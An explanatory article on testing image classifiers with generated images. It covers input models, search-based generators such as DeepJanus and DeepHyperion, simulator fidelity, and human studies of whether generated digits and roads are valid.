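# Testing image classifiers with simulator-generated images: input models, fidelity and use in safety-critical engineering

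## What an input model is and when a generated image is a fair test

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "pizza". The network computes a score for each label from the pixel values and returns the label with the highest score. The scores add up to one, and people read them as degrees of confidence. The network learns from labelled examples, not from rules written by a programmer, so reading the code reveals little about where it will fail. Developers have to run it on images with known labels and count the errors.

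Test images can come from a camera or from an input model, which is a set of adjustable parameters, with constraints on them, from which software can produce a picture of a scene. Engineers use input models to test networks for cars, aircraft and spacecraft. Many of those networks are not strictly classifiers. For example, a detector draws boxes around objects, and a steering network returns an angle.

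### What a held-out test set misses

Developers usually test a classifier without generated images. Before training, they set aside part of their labelled collection (the held-out test set), and afterwards they report the share of it that the network labels correctly. The weakness of this test is that the collection contains unusual conditions only about as often as the photographers met them.

Fog is rare in BDD100K, a large collection of driving photographs. The validation set holds 10,000 images, according to *Robust Onion* (2026). When *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) split the collection by weather, only 13 of the validation images were foggy, and the study left fog out because results on so few images could not be representative. A classifier that failed on all 13 would lose only 0.13 percentage points of overall accuracy. Accuracy measured on the foggy images alone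 would change by almost eight points with each image. Even ordinary weather is unevenly represented. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) cut BDD100K into single-object pictures for a classifier, and its test split has 2,476 pictures in clear weather and 640 under an overcast sky.

*SafeFix* (2025), a method for repairing classifiers, uses the term "rare-case slice" for all images that share a combination of attributes (such as overcast, dusk and bicycle) and together make up less than a set fraction of the training data, such as 5 per cent. A classifier can do badly on such a slice with little effect on its overall accuracy.

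Generated images can give a more accurate estimate of a classifier's performance than a small real test set when real images are scarce. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) estimated how well disease classifiers work for particular patient groups, once from a small real test set and once from a large synthetic one, and compared both estimates with results from a large real set. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the synthetic estimate was off by 0.081 on average and the small real set's estimate by 0.183. For larger groups, the synthetic estimate was less accurate, with an average error of 0.178 compared with 0.070 for the small real set. The images came from a generative network rather than a simulator, and the group size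 above which the small real set is more accurate would change with a different generator.

### Three ways to make a test image

A test input generator is a program that produces new inputs to expose errors in a network. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort these programs into three families by what they change. *XMutant* (2025) and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) use the same division under slightly different names.

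Pixel methods start from an image that the network labels correctly and add noise or small patches, or raise the brightness, until the label changes. They work on any image, but the results stay close to the original, and a camera rarely produces such corruptions unless it is broken. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider these methods more relevant to security than to ordinary function. Adding noise also does not change the direction a car faces or the position of the sun.

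Latent-space methods use a generative network that has learned from a collection of training images to turn a short list of numbers (the latent vector) into an image. The tester changes the numbers to change the image. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, do this with StyleGAN, a generator that spreads image features over several layers of numbers. In one version, the first three layers mostly govern shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. This method can alter the starting image much more than pixel noise does, but the tester cannot directly specify a change such as turning an object twenty degrees to the left. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), moving through the latent space often changes several attributes at once or produces images that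 no longer make sense. The generator also depends on its training photographs, so it is unlikely to learn to depict fog well from a collection with only 13 foggy images.

Model-based methods change the parameters of an input model, and these have names, units and ranges. The price is that somebody must have the model. (This may be why the family sometimes drops out of view: *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) discusses only pixel and generative approaches.)

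Much of this field shares a premise with Riccio and Tonella (2020), who introduced the DeepJanus generator in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. They write that developing input models is standard practice in several domains, including automotive and aerospace engineering, and that for image classification one can construct a model, for instance in the Unity game engine, or reverse engineer it from existing images. Their only reference for the claim about standard practice is a 1997 textbook on object-oriented software design, which is not a survey of industry practice. For cars there is some support in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024), which calls scenario-based virtual testing the norm for autonomous vehicles. For image classification, one can build a model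 of a van or a handwritten 5, but nobody has one that covers a thousand everyday categories at once. In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella found no effective input model for ImageNet, a database of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and did not run their model-based tool on it. Weißl and colleagues also describe such models as typically unavailable for data of that richness.

### The loop, with a van

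In an invented example, a classifier sorts vehicles into cars, vans and trucks. The scene is one van in an empty car park, and the input model has three parameters: the van's angle to the camera, the compass direction of the sunlight, and the van's distance from the camera.

1. The generator picks values, say 40 degrees, sun in the east, 20 metres.
2. It checks them against the constraints. Suppose the van must be at least 40 pixels wide in the picture, which rules out the longer distances when the van stands end-on. Values that break a constraint go back for replacement.
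3. The simulator renders the image.
4. The generator reads the label off the scene. It put a van there, so the correct answer is "van".
5. The network under test runs on the image and returns 0.62 for van, 0.30 for truck and 0.08 for car.
6. The generator scores the result. Riccio and Tonella use the confidence in the correct label minus the highest confidence in any other, which here gives 0.32. A positive score means a correct answer, a score near zero a close call, and a negative score an error.
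7. The generator picks new values close to those that scored low. At 55 degrees, with the sun behind the van, the network returns 0.45 for van and 0.48 for truck. The score is −0.03, and the tester has a failure along with the exact conditions that produced it.

With the angle in steps of one degree (360 values), the light in steps of five degrees (72) and the distance from 5 to 50 metres in half-metre steps (91), there are 2,358,720 possible images. At ten images a second, testing them all takes a little under three days, so an engineer could still try every combination of these three parameters. Adding cloud cover and camera height, with 50 values each, increases the time to nearly nineteen years. Random sampling helps little if the failures occupy a small part of the parameter space.

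Search-based testing therefore uses an optimisation algorithm to choose the parameter values. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, perhaps 100, each of which is one setting of the parameters. In each generation it makes altered copies, sometimes combining two parents, then scores the offspring and keeps the best. Candidates are easy to rank on a single score, but testers usually have two aims: a low score from step 6, and a large difference from the failures already found, because a hundred pictures of the same badly lit van expose only one problem. Pareto selection handles both aims without adding them into one score. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

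*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) turned this into NSGA-II, an algorithm that many software testers use. It gives rank one to the undominated candidates, sets them aside, gives rank two to those that are now undominated, and so on. Within a rank, candidates with a larger crowding distance come first. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) defines this distance as a sum over the aims. For each aim, the algorithm sorts the candidates and measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours. The candidates at either end get an infinite value, which protects them. In each generation, NSGA-II pools parents with offspring, orders the pool by dominance and then by crowding distance, and removes the worst half (*Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm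 II (NSGA-II)*, 2022).

A search designed to find failures will return mostly failures, so their share among the generated images does not indicate how often the network would fail on the road.

### What the game engine supplies

Steps 3 and 4 use a game engine. A scene in Unity consists of objects that represent props, scenery, cameras and so on. According to Unity's *Meshes, Materials, Shaders and Textures*, a mesh defines an object's shape, a material defines how its surface should appear, often with the help of a bitmap texture, and a shader is the small program that calculates the colour of each pixel. Once the scene also has lights and a camera position, the engine can draw the view. Each of these is a number or a file that a test generator can change.

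The engine can label each image automatically because it holds a complete description of the scene before it draws anything. *Unity Perception* (Borkman, Crespi and colleagues, 2021) describes an add-on that uses this description. A person tags each 3D object once, for instance as "motorcycle", and the software then computes the ground truth for every frame from the state of the scene and the rendering. This saves more work for a detector, where a person would otherwise draw every box, than for a classifier, where each image needs only a one-word label. The package also varies position, rotation, texture and lighting at random, so once someone has modelled fog, a thousand foggy scenes take no more labour than a thousand clear ones.

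Their own demonstration also shows a limit, although it involved training a detector rather than testing a classifier. They scanned 63 grocery products, rendered 400,000 labelled images and tested the detector on real photographs. Trained on rendered images alone, it reached a mean average precision of 0.381, compared with 0.450 for a detector trained on 760 real photographs. Further training on 76 real photographs raised the first detector's score to 0.528. The rendered images evidently carried a lot of information but also differed from photographs in some way that affected the network's performance.

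### When an error counts

A label taken from the scene can be correct even when a classifier could not reasonably be expected to infer it from the image. If the car park model had no 40-pixel constraint and allowed distances up to 400 metres, the van could shrink to a speck and still be labelled "van". Misclassifying that image would not be evidence of a fault in the network.

Ordinary software can reject bad input. A square-root function, for example, can raise an error when it gets a negative number. But an animal classifier that gets a photograph of a car still returns some animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. Under this definition, an image in which the object is a speck too small to identify is invalid, even if the landscape around it looks perfect.

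Label preservation is a separate condition, meaning that the image must still match its assigned label. Pixel and latent-space methods reuse the starting image's label, on the assumption that their changes are too small to alter it. But if a handwritten 5 is bent until its lower loop closes, it becomes a valid 6, and a network that correctly classifies it as a 6 is recorded as making an error. When Riccio and Tonella had people check images from five generators, the share of images that kept their label varied greatly. Labels are more reliable in a 3D scene, as long as the parameters move the van and its surroundings without reshaping the van.

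Realism is how much an image looks like one from a real camera, and it is separate from whether the image is valid and keeps its label. A flat grey van on a plain white background meets both of those conditions but does not look like a photograph. The speck in the perfect landscape looks realistic but fails at least one of them.

A fair test must also show a scene that the network ought to cope with. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and light, in which a system's makers intend it to work. It is the natural source for the ranges in an input model. An upside-down van is easy to recognise, but it lies outside the domain of most parking cameras. Riccio and Tonella point to ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, which requires engineers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible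 or take countermeasures.

### Fidelity, and agreement for the wrong reason

An image can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because the network may react to it differently than to a real photograph of the same scene. Fidelity is the agreement between simulated and real images in the respects that matter for the test. Cheng and colleagues make this precise. They write a scene description as a list of attributes with values (car in front: yes; rain: yes) and consider all real images that match it. For a simulated image x′, a real image x and a network f:

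- Input fidelity holds if some matching x is close to x′ in its pixels, D(x′, x) ≤ ε.
- Output fidelity holds if the network's answers are close, D(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ ε, with a distance and a tolerance suited to outputs.
- Latent-feature fidelity compares values from the network's inner layers in the same way.
- Safety-aware fidelity requires only that both answers raise the same safety concern.

Pixel agreement guarantees output agreement only if the pixel difference is smaller than the change the network can tolerate without altering its answer. Neural networks often tolerate only small changes, so a photo-realistic image is not automatically a good substitute for a photograph. The safety-aware version allows some differences in output. In the paper's example of emergency braking, the test is not harmed if the network misses a distant car in the rendering but finds it in the photograph, whereas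 it fails if the network finds a near car in only one of the two images.

No one has every real image that matches a description, so testers compare the generated image with the nearest photograph they have. This gives a cautious overestimate of the gap between generated and real images, but it also makes the check weakest for fog and other rare conditions, where the simulator was supposed to help most.

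A network can give the same output for a real image and its synthetic twin for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that issues the same steering command for both, but because of a pedestrian in one and a misread road sign in the other. The paper proposes finding the smallest change to each image that would shift the network's output, mapping the pixels involved, and comparing the two maps. A follow-up, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), applied this idea to ten image generators and three driving networks, one for steering and two that mark out road areas and lane lines. Agreement in appearance or in output was at best weakly correlated with agreement in these maps. The 2025 paper reported that tuning a generator on the new measure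 improved the generator, but that advantage disappeared on the 2026 benchmark. None of the three networks is a classifier, but the method needs only a numeric output to raise or lower, so it would also work with a classifier's confidence in its label.

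## Handwritten digits and roads: input models for the DeepJanus generator

DeepJanus, the test generator that Riccio and Tonella introduced in 2020, needs an input model for every kind of image it produces. They gave it one for handwritten digits and one for roads. The digits were available only as pictures, so the software recovers a model from each picture. Riccio and Tonella wrote the road model directly, and a driving simulator draws the pictures from it.

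### From a bitmap to curves and back

The digits come from MNIST, a database of 70,000 handwritten numerals in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. To make the digits adjustable, Riccio and Tonella use Potrace, a program that traces the outlines of shapes in a bitmap. Selinger (2003) describes the steps in *Potrace*. The program works on pure black and white, so the grey levels must be removed first. It then follows the pixel edges between black and white to form closed paths, and can discard paths that enclose only a few pixels as specks. For each remaining path, it finds the polygon with the fewest sides that still follows the path to within about half a pixel. It then rounds the polygon into Bézier curves, keeping any corners that are sharp enough.

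A Bézier curve of this kind depends on four points:

z(t) = (1 − t)³z₀ + 3t(1 − t)²z₁ + 3t²(1 − t)z₂ + t³z₃, with t running from 0 to 1.

The curve starts at z₀ and ends at z₃. It bends towards the two points in between but usually does not pass through them. The parameters of the input model are the coordinates of all these points, which are stored in an SVG file (a text format for drawings).

To change a digit, DeepJanus picks one of the points at random and moves it a short way. Two open-source graphics libraries then draw the altered outline as a new 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, which goes to the classifier. In the formula, moving z₁ by a distance δ moves the curve by 3t(1 − t)²δ, which is largest a third of the way along, at 4/9 of δ. The experiments used displacements between 0.01 and 0.6. If the unit is one pixel of the grid, the largest single move of z₁ shifts the outline by about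 a quarter of a pixel, so a visible change takes many moves.

Potrace follows the edge of the ink rather than the path of the pen, so a stroke has an outline on both sides. Moving one point makes the stroke thicker or thinner at that spot, and bending the stroke takes matching moves on both sides. Many different outlines fit the same bitmap, as Selinger points out, so the traced digit is only one plausible reconstruction. He designed Potrace for high-resolution scans and warns that no tracing works well on very small images, such as a ten-point screen font, where a letter is about ten pixels high. He expects decent results on scanned handwriting at moderate resolution, but an MNIST digit is much closer in size to the screen font than to a scanned page.

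The SVG file does not label the drawing as a 5. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) reuse the digit model and state that its points must stay inside the 28 by 28 grid. A search can satisfy this constraint and still bend a 5 into a 6.

### A road from ten points

The road model is used to test a network that predicts a steering angle, rather than a class, from a car's onboard camera image. A single image is not enough to tell whether a slightly wrong angle would matter, so each test is a whole drive in BeamNG, a driving simulator with a detailed physics engine.

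The input is a road whose centre line is a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve through control points. The coordinates of those points are the parameters. The starting roads in the experiments have ten points. The first is at a fixed position and each of the others is 25 metres from the one before, in a random direction, so a road is a little over 225 metres long. Software computes closely spaced positions along the spline, and the simulator builds the road surface from them. Everything else stays the same from test to test: flat ground, two asphalt lanes of fixed width, a yellow line in the middle and white lines at the edges, grass on both sides, and a clear day.

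When DeepJanus moves a control point, the new road has to meet three constraints:

- The start and end points are different.
- The whole road fits inside a square of fixed size.
- The road does not cross itself.

None of them limits how sharp a bend may be, which Riccio and Tonella check only after the search. With roads, the correct outcome of a test is never in doubt, unlike the label of a deformed 5, because the car has to stay in its lane and the simulator records where it is.

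### Pairs on either side of an error

DeepJanus searches for inputs at which a network starts to fail. Riccio and Tonella call this boundary the frontier of behaviours and define it as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the network handles one input in each pair correctly and fails on the other. A generator that searches only for errors can end up producing scribbles and hairpin bends on which any network would fail. A digit classifier passes if people cannot read the digits on the failing side of its frontier either, and any readable digits there count as faults.

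Each candidate x in the search is a pair of inputs, m₁ and m₂. The search starts from seeds, which are inputs the network handles correctly. DeepJanus makes two copies of a seed and alters one. It then scores every pair with two fitness functions and uses NSGA-II, the algorithm from the previous section, to manage the trade-off between them.

DeepJanus maximises f₁:

f₁(x) = spars(x, A) − k · dist(m₁, m₂)

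Here A is the archive, a store of the best frontier pairs so far, and spars(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest pair in it. dist(m₁, m₂) is the distance between the two members of the pair, measured for digits as the Euclidean distance between their pixel grids and for roads as the amount of editing needed to turn one sequence of points and angles into the other. The experiments set k to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads. If a pair of digits lies 5 units from its nearest neighbour in the archive and its members are 1 unit apart, f₁ is 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.9, so novelty counts for far more than closeness. Riccio and Tonella added the sparseness term because early runs without it got stuck in a tiny part of the frontier.

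DeepJanus minimises f₂:

f₂(x) = eval(m₁) · eval(m₂) if the product is above zero, and −1 otherwise

The function eval is positive when the network behaves correctly and negative when it does not. For digits, as for the van in the car park, it is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. For roads, it is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane. This value becomes negative as soon as the centre of mass leaves the lane.

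The following confidences are invented. In each cell for m₁ and m₂, the first number is the confidence in "5" and the second is the highest confidence in any other digit.

| State of the pair | m₁ | m₂ | eval(m₁) | eval(m₂) | Product | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both nearly wrong | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
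| Astride the frontier | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.012 | −1 |
| Both wrong | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Because the value is fixed at −1, a pair's score does not improve when its failing member fails by a wider margin. If both members fail, the product becomes positive again and the pair no longer scores −1. The search therefore settles at the frontier and spreads out along it.

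Only pairs that straddle the frontier can enter the archive. DeepJanus measures the distance between each new pair and its nearest neighbour in the archive. If the distance exceeds a threshold (4 for digits, 35 for roads), DeepJanus adds the new pair. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has members closer together. A higher threshold gives a smaller archive with more varied pairs.

Mutation changes one member of a pair by moving one point of its model. DeepJanus then checks that the result meets the constraints and that the new image or road differs from both its parent and the other member, because a very small move can leave the drawn digit unchanged. If a check fails, it tries again. Repopulation keeps the search from stalling by replacing a few of the worst pairs in each generation (up to 10 of 100 for digits, up to 2 of 12 for roads) with new ones, preferably made from seeds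 that have not yet produced anything in the archive.

A digit run lasted 4,000 generations and produced about 400,000 mutated digits, while a road run lasted 100 generations and produced about 1,200 mutated roads. Road runs had fewer generations because each road takes longer to test. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, classifying a digit usually takes milliseconds and a simulated drive several minutes.

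### Digits that people could still read

If the frontier measures quality, it should differ between a good network and a bad one. To test this, Riccio and Tonella trained two digit classifiers with the same small convolutional architecture and the same 60,000 images. They varied only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. A rate of 1 gave 99.11% accuracy on the held-out test set, and 0.001 gave 84.34%.

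Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on both classifiers, once for each of the ten digits, and kept the misclassified member of each pair. From these they picked 90 images per classifier, nine for each digit, which ranged from close to a clean specimen in a handwriting-like font to very far from it. Twenty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, named the digits and rated their confidence from −2 to +2. Each worker saw nine of the 180 images and an easy one as an attention check, so only one person judged each of the 180.

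The judges recognised the seed's digit in 82 of the 90 images from the weaker classifier's frontier and in 69 of the 90 from the stronger one's. If the true shares were equal, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1.4 per cent of such samples. The judges' confidence differed more clearly. On a scale where 1 meant "quite confident" and 2 meant "very confident", their average for the recognised images was 1.52 for the weaker classifier and only 0.46 for the stronger. Riccio and Tonella's later definition of validity requires a confident label, so some of the 69 would probably not meet it. Even so, the search found dozens of digits that people could read but that a classifier with 99.11% accuracy misclassified.

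The paper counts the remaining 21 and 8 images as invalid, which conflates validity with label preservation. It puts a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 in the same category as an unreadable scribble, although only the scribble is really invalid. A tester could relabel the 6 and still use it, but could not use the scribble. The confidence ratings suggest that the category contains both kinds of image. For the 21 images from the stronger classifier's frontier, the ratings averaged −0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.34, so some judges must have been fairly sure of their different answer.

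Riccio and Tonella also measured how far an input can move from a reference before the network fails. The reference is the font's version of the digit or, for roads, a straight road, and the radius of a frontier is the average distance of its inputs from that reference. The radius on the failing side of the frontier was 10.60 for the stronger digit classifier and 10.33 for the weaker, a statistically significant difference of less than 3 per cent. The difference was easier for people to see. Two evaluators compared pairs of images, one from each frontier, and in 77 of the 81 cases where they agreed on which was easier to read, they chose the weaker classifier's image.

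### Roads and the 47-foot rule

Both steering networks use NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design and were trained to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which computes the best steering angle from the road's geometry. The weaker network was trained on a single road shaped like a sine wave, while the better network's training set included 30 varied roads.

For roads, Riccio and Tonella could use a written rule instead of human judges. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) recommends a minimum curve radius for each speed limit. At 15 mph, the speed of the simulated drives, the minimum is 47 feet (14.3 metres). A frontier road with a tighter bend counts as invalid. By this rule, 1 of the 142 frontier roads for the better driver was valid, as were 56 of the 229 for the weaker driver.

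This contrast is much larger than the one for digits, but it depends on the exact minimum set for a valid road's tightest bend. The better driver's one valid road clears that minimum by 0.37 feet (11 centimetres). Most of the weaker driver's failures on valid roads also happened on roads that only just met it. The tightest bends on its 56 valid roads average 49.3 feet, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so a minimum of 50 feet would probably have disqualified more than half of them.

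The sine-wave training road follows y = 10 sin(x/10), in metres, which gives a radius of 10 metres (33 feet) at the top of each wave. The weaker driver was therefore trained on bends tighter than the recommended minimum, so a lack of sharp bends in training does not explain those failures. But the bends always alternated in the same regular pattern. This fits Riccio and Tonella's reason for choosing the road, which was to imitate unrepresentative training data, a common fault in deep learning systems.

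The radius gave a less clear result for roads than for digits. Measured on roads where the car failed, it was 57.2 for the better driver and 55.6 for the weaker, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Measured on roads the car still managed, it was 56.0 and 52.9, a statistically significant difference. Evaluators also compared one road from each frontier. In 79 of the 88 cases where they agreed on which was easier to drive, they chose the weaker driver's road.

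### Human recognition and a written rule

The curve rule has practical advantages over the survey. It is easy to apply, it gives the same result every time, and it comes from people with no stake in the test. DeepJanus could have enforced it during the search as a fourth constraint. A survey with one judge per image is noisy, and the judging happens too late to guide a search through 400,000 digits.

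People who look at a digit decide whether it still has a recognisable label, but a road with a bend too tight for the AASHTO guideline is still plainly a road with a lane to follow. On the better driver's invalid roads, the tightest bend had an average radius of 37 feet. Taking it at 15 mph requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, which ordinary tyres can supply on dry asphalt, so a car that leaves its lane there has still driven badly. The guideline instead supports the claim that engineers would not normally build such a road for that speed. That claim concerns the operational design domain more than validity, and it holds only as far as real roads follow the guideline, which an old mountain road may not.

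The rule also checks only one property. A road that swings left and right for its whole length would pass if every bend were at 48 feet, although a human judge might find it absurd. The rule applies to the geometry in the input model, so it doesn't check whether BeamNG's asphalt looks like asphalt in images from a real camera. Riccio and Tonella did not need to know that for their experiment because both drivers were trained on BeamNG images, but for the same reason, their results provide no evidence about the sim-to-real gap.

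### Comparison with a pixel-based tool

Riccio and Tonella also ran DLFuzz on the same seed digits. DLFuzz changes an image's pixels directly, using the network's gradients to find small changes that lead to an error. Its failing images had an average radius of 9.89 for the stronger classifier and 9.98 for the weaker. The stronger classifier should have had the larger radius, but the difference was not significant, so DLFuzz did not distinguish the two classifiers as DeepJanus did. It could not test the steering networks because it alters one stored image at a time, not the road the car is driving on.

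The result on separating the two classifiers is solid, but two other claims from the comparison need more care. The paper takes DeepJanus's larger radius as a sign that it explores the frontier more thoroughly, but the radius measures distance from a reference digit, not how much of the frontier a tool has covered. DLFuzz also keeps its images close to the seeds by design. The paper also says that DeepJanus's digits look more realistic and that DLFuzz's look like blurred, noisy copies. The example images support this, but the human judges saw no DLFuzz images.

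### From pairs to maps of features

An archive of frontier pairs still leaves a developer to work out what the failing digits have in common. DeepHyperion addresses this with the same two input models and a different search. Zohdinasab and colleagues first had three members of their team label MNIST digits by hand, 30 in a pilot and 600 afterwards, and describe them in words. This produced four features, which were boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. The team then looked for a formula to match each one. The number of light pixels correlated well with boldness (0.67), and the total length of the gaps between segments correlated very well with discontinuity (0.90). The best formula for rotation had a correlation of 0.43. No formula matched smoothness, on which the labellers often disagreed, so the team dropped that feature.

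Two features form the axes of a grid, and each cell represents one combination of their values, such as thin and strongly tilted. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, picks a filled cell at random, mutates its input, measures the features of the result and finds the matching cell. It keeps the new input if that cell is empty or if the new input is closer to an error (or further into one) than the input already there. The finished map has a critical input in every cell that the search reached.

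In one-hour runs that all started from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 different cells for each pair of features, significantly more than DeepJanus or DLFuzz. It also produced an average of between 1,163 and 7,292 failing digits per run, depending on the features, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. These totals overstate the gap with DeepJanus, whose archive is designed to discard near-duplicates. DeepHyperion also lacks the correctly classified partner that keeps a failing digit close to the frontier, and its score keeps improving as the network becomes more confidently wrong. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that many of the bold failures are 5s in which part of the stroke forms a circle, so they could pass for a 6 or a 9. Some of the failures on the map may therefore be digits with the wrong label.

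The maps gave useful clues for digits, for instance that thin, left-leaning 5s are very likely to be misclassified. They were less helpful for roads, where combining the number of turns with the tightest bend did not reveal any region where failure was very likely. Such regions appeared once the map included how the car drove, such as how close it kept to the edge of the lane, but that nearly describes the failure itself.

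Later tools from the same group made the search more efficient and let developers target particular kinds of input. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) favours inputs whose earlier mutants were added to the map, which made the search up to 65% more efficient. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) targets a single cell of the map, for developers who already know which kind of input causes problems in use, and reports up to 29 times as many failures of the desired kind as a baseline. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) adds a surrogate model, a fast approximation that helps when each real test takes a lot of computation, and reports an average of up to 60 times as many.

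All of these tools need someone to build an input model. Researchers have extended the DeepJanus approach to house numbers and to eye images made with Unity, but each new domain takes new work. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (2026), Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella named the need for a high-quality model as the main limitation of this family of tools. Their new tool, DeepTheia, can alter images with a diffusion model, a generative network trained on pictures, and takes its features from the inner layers of a neural network. It also works on the everyday photographs of ImageNet, for which nobody had managed to define measurable features by hand. However, the axes of its map no longer have names such as boldness. In a study, independent assessors could make sense of the groupings in over 78% of cases.

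Generative networks are also used to search for frontier pairs in MNIST. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) produced 25 pairs at each of several settings and had people check whether the digits were plausible. With the generator unrestricted, 44% passed. When its latent vectors were moved 40% of the way towards their average, which makes the images more typical and less varied, 80% passed. The shares for DeepJanus's traced digits were 77% and 91%, although the classifiers and the questions the judges answered were different.

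## House numbers and photographs: how often generated images are valid

Traced outlines suit MNIST unusually well because each image contains little besides a light digit in the middle of a black background. In their 2022 study of validity, Riccio and Tonella applied the same digit model to photographs of house numbers and looked for a comparable model of everyday objects. They also ran four competing generators on the same tasks.

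### Five generators and 220 assessors

The house numbers came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of 600,000 colour photographs of single digits, each 32 by 32 pixels. The everyday objects came from ImageNet. For each dataset, Riccio and Tonella ran every generator against one widely used classifier until the generator had produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. To keep the experiment manageable, they started all the digits from a 5 and all the ImageNet pictures from a pizza.

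Two of the competing tools, DLFuzz (from the earlier comparison with DeepJanus) and DeepXplore, modify pixels. DeepXplore adds patches of random pixels or changes the brightness. The other two use generative networks. Sinvad adds a random value to one number in the latent vector. Feature Perturbations alters the output of the network's first layers and keeps the values within the range seen in training.

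Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each image, and 220 workers took part in total. For a digit, they picked one of the ten digits or an option for images that were not a digit of the right kind. For an ImageNet picture, they chose whether it showed a pizza, the object the network had wrongly predicted, another real-world object or no real-world object, so almost anything recognisable could count as valid. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two workers disagreed about validity. This removed at most 7 images per tool on MNIST, but between 24 and 32 on SVHN.

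In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of the remaining images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
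| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | input model | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | no model |

A tester needs images that are valid and still correctly labelled. Out of 100 MNIST images, DLFuzz produced about 98 that met both conditions, DeepJanus 89, DeepXplore 69, Sinvad 56 and Feature Perturbations 50. DLFuzz does well because it barely alters its starting images, but this also means it tests the network on little beyond what the dataset already contained.

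The ImageNet figures are much less certain because they cover one object, with 20 images per tool. A generator whose true validity rate was 86% would still produce 20 valid images out of 20 about 5% of the time.

### The digit model on house numbers

About 89% of the images DeepJanus generated for MNIST were valid, compared with about 4% for SVHN. Riccio and Tonella used the same vector model for both datasets because both contain digits. But photographs of house numbers also have colours, uneven light, textured backgrounds and sometimes part of the next digit. The model has no parameters for these, so it keeps only the contours and redraws them in black and white.

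People could still read a digit in 46 of the 76 house numbers on which they agreed, but only about four of those 46 were still 5s. The neighbouring digits may be part of the reason, since a contour drawing has no colour or shading to set the central digit apart. Even the four usable images are weak evidence about the classifier, because it learned from colour photographs and a camera would not produce a pure black-and-white picture of a house.

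The size of the drop depends partly on how people are asked. Weißl and colleagues also ran DeepJanus on SVHN, with a different classifier and starting images from all ten digits. About twenty people viewed ten images per tool and could tick several digits for each image. DeepJanus scored 83% for validity and 69% for label preservation on MNIST digits, compared with 79% and 33% on house numbers. Validity hardly differed, but label preservation again fell by more than half. Ten images per tool is a small sample, and neither survey gives a precise rate for the digit model, but in both surveys it preserved labels much less often on house numbers.

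Riccio and Tonella conclude that model-based generation works when it has a high-quality representation of the domain, which they lacked for ImageNet. The contrast between MNIST and SVHN supports this, because both used the same generator and nearly the same model. The contrast also means that a good result on one kind of image gives little assurance about another, even when the datasets share the same labels.

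### Validators that measure reconstruction error

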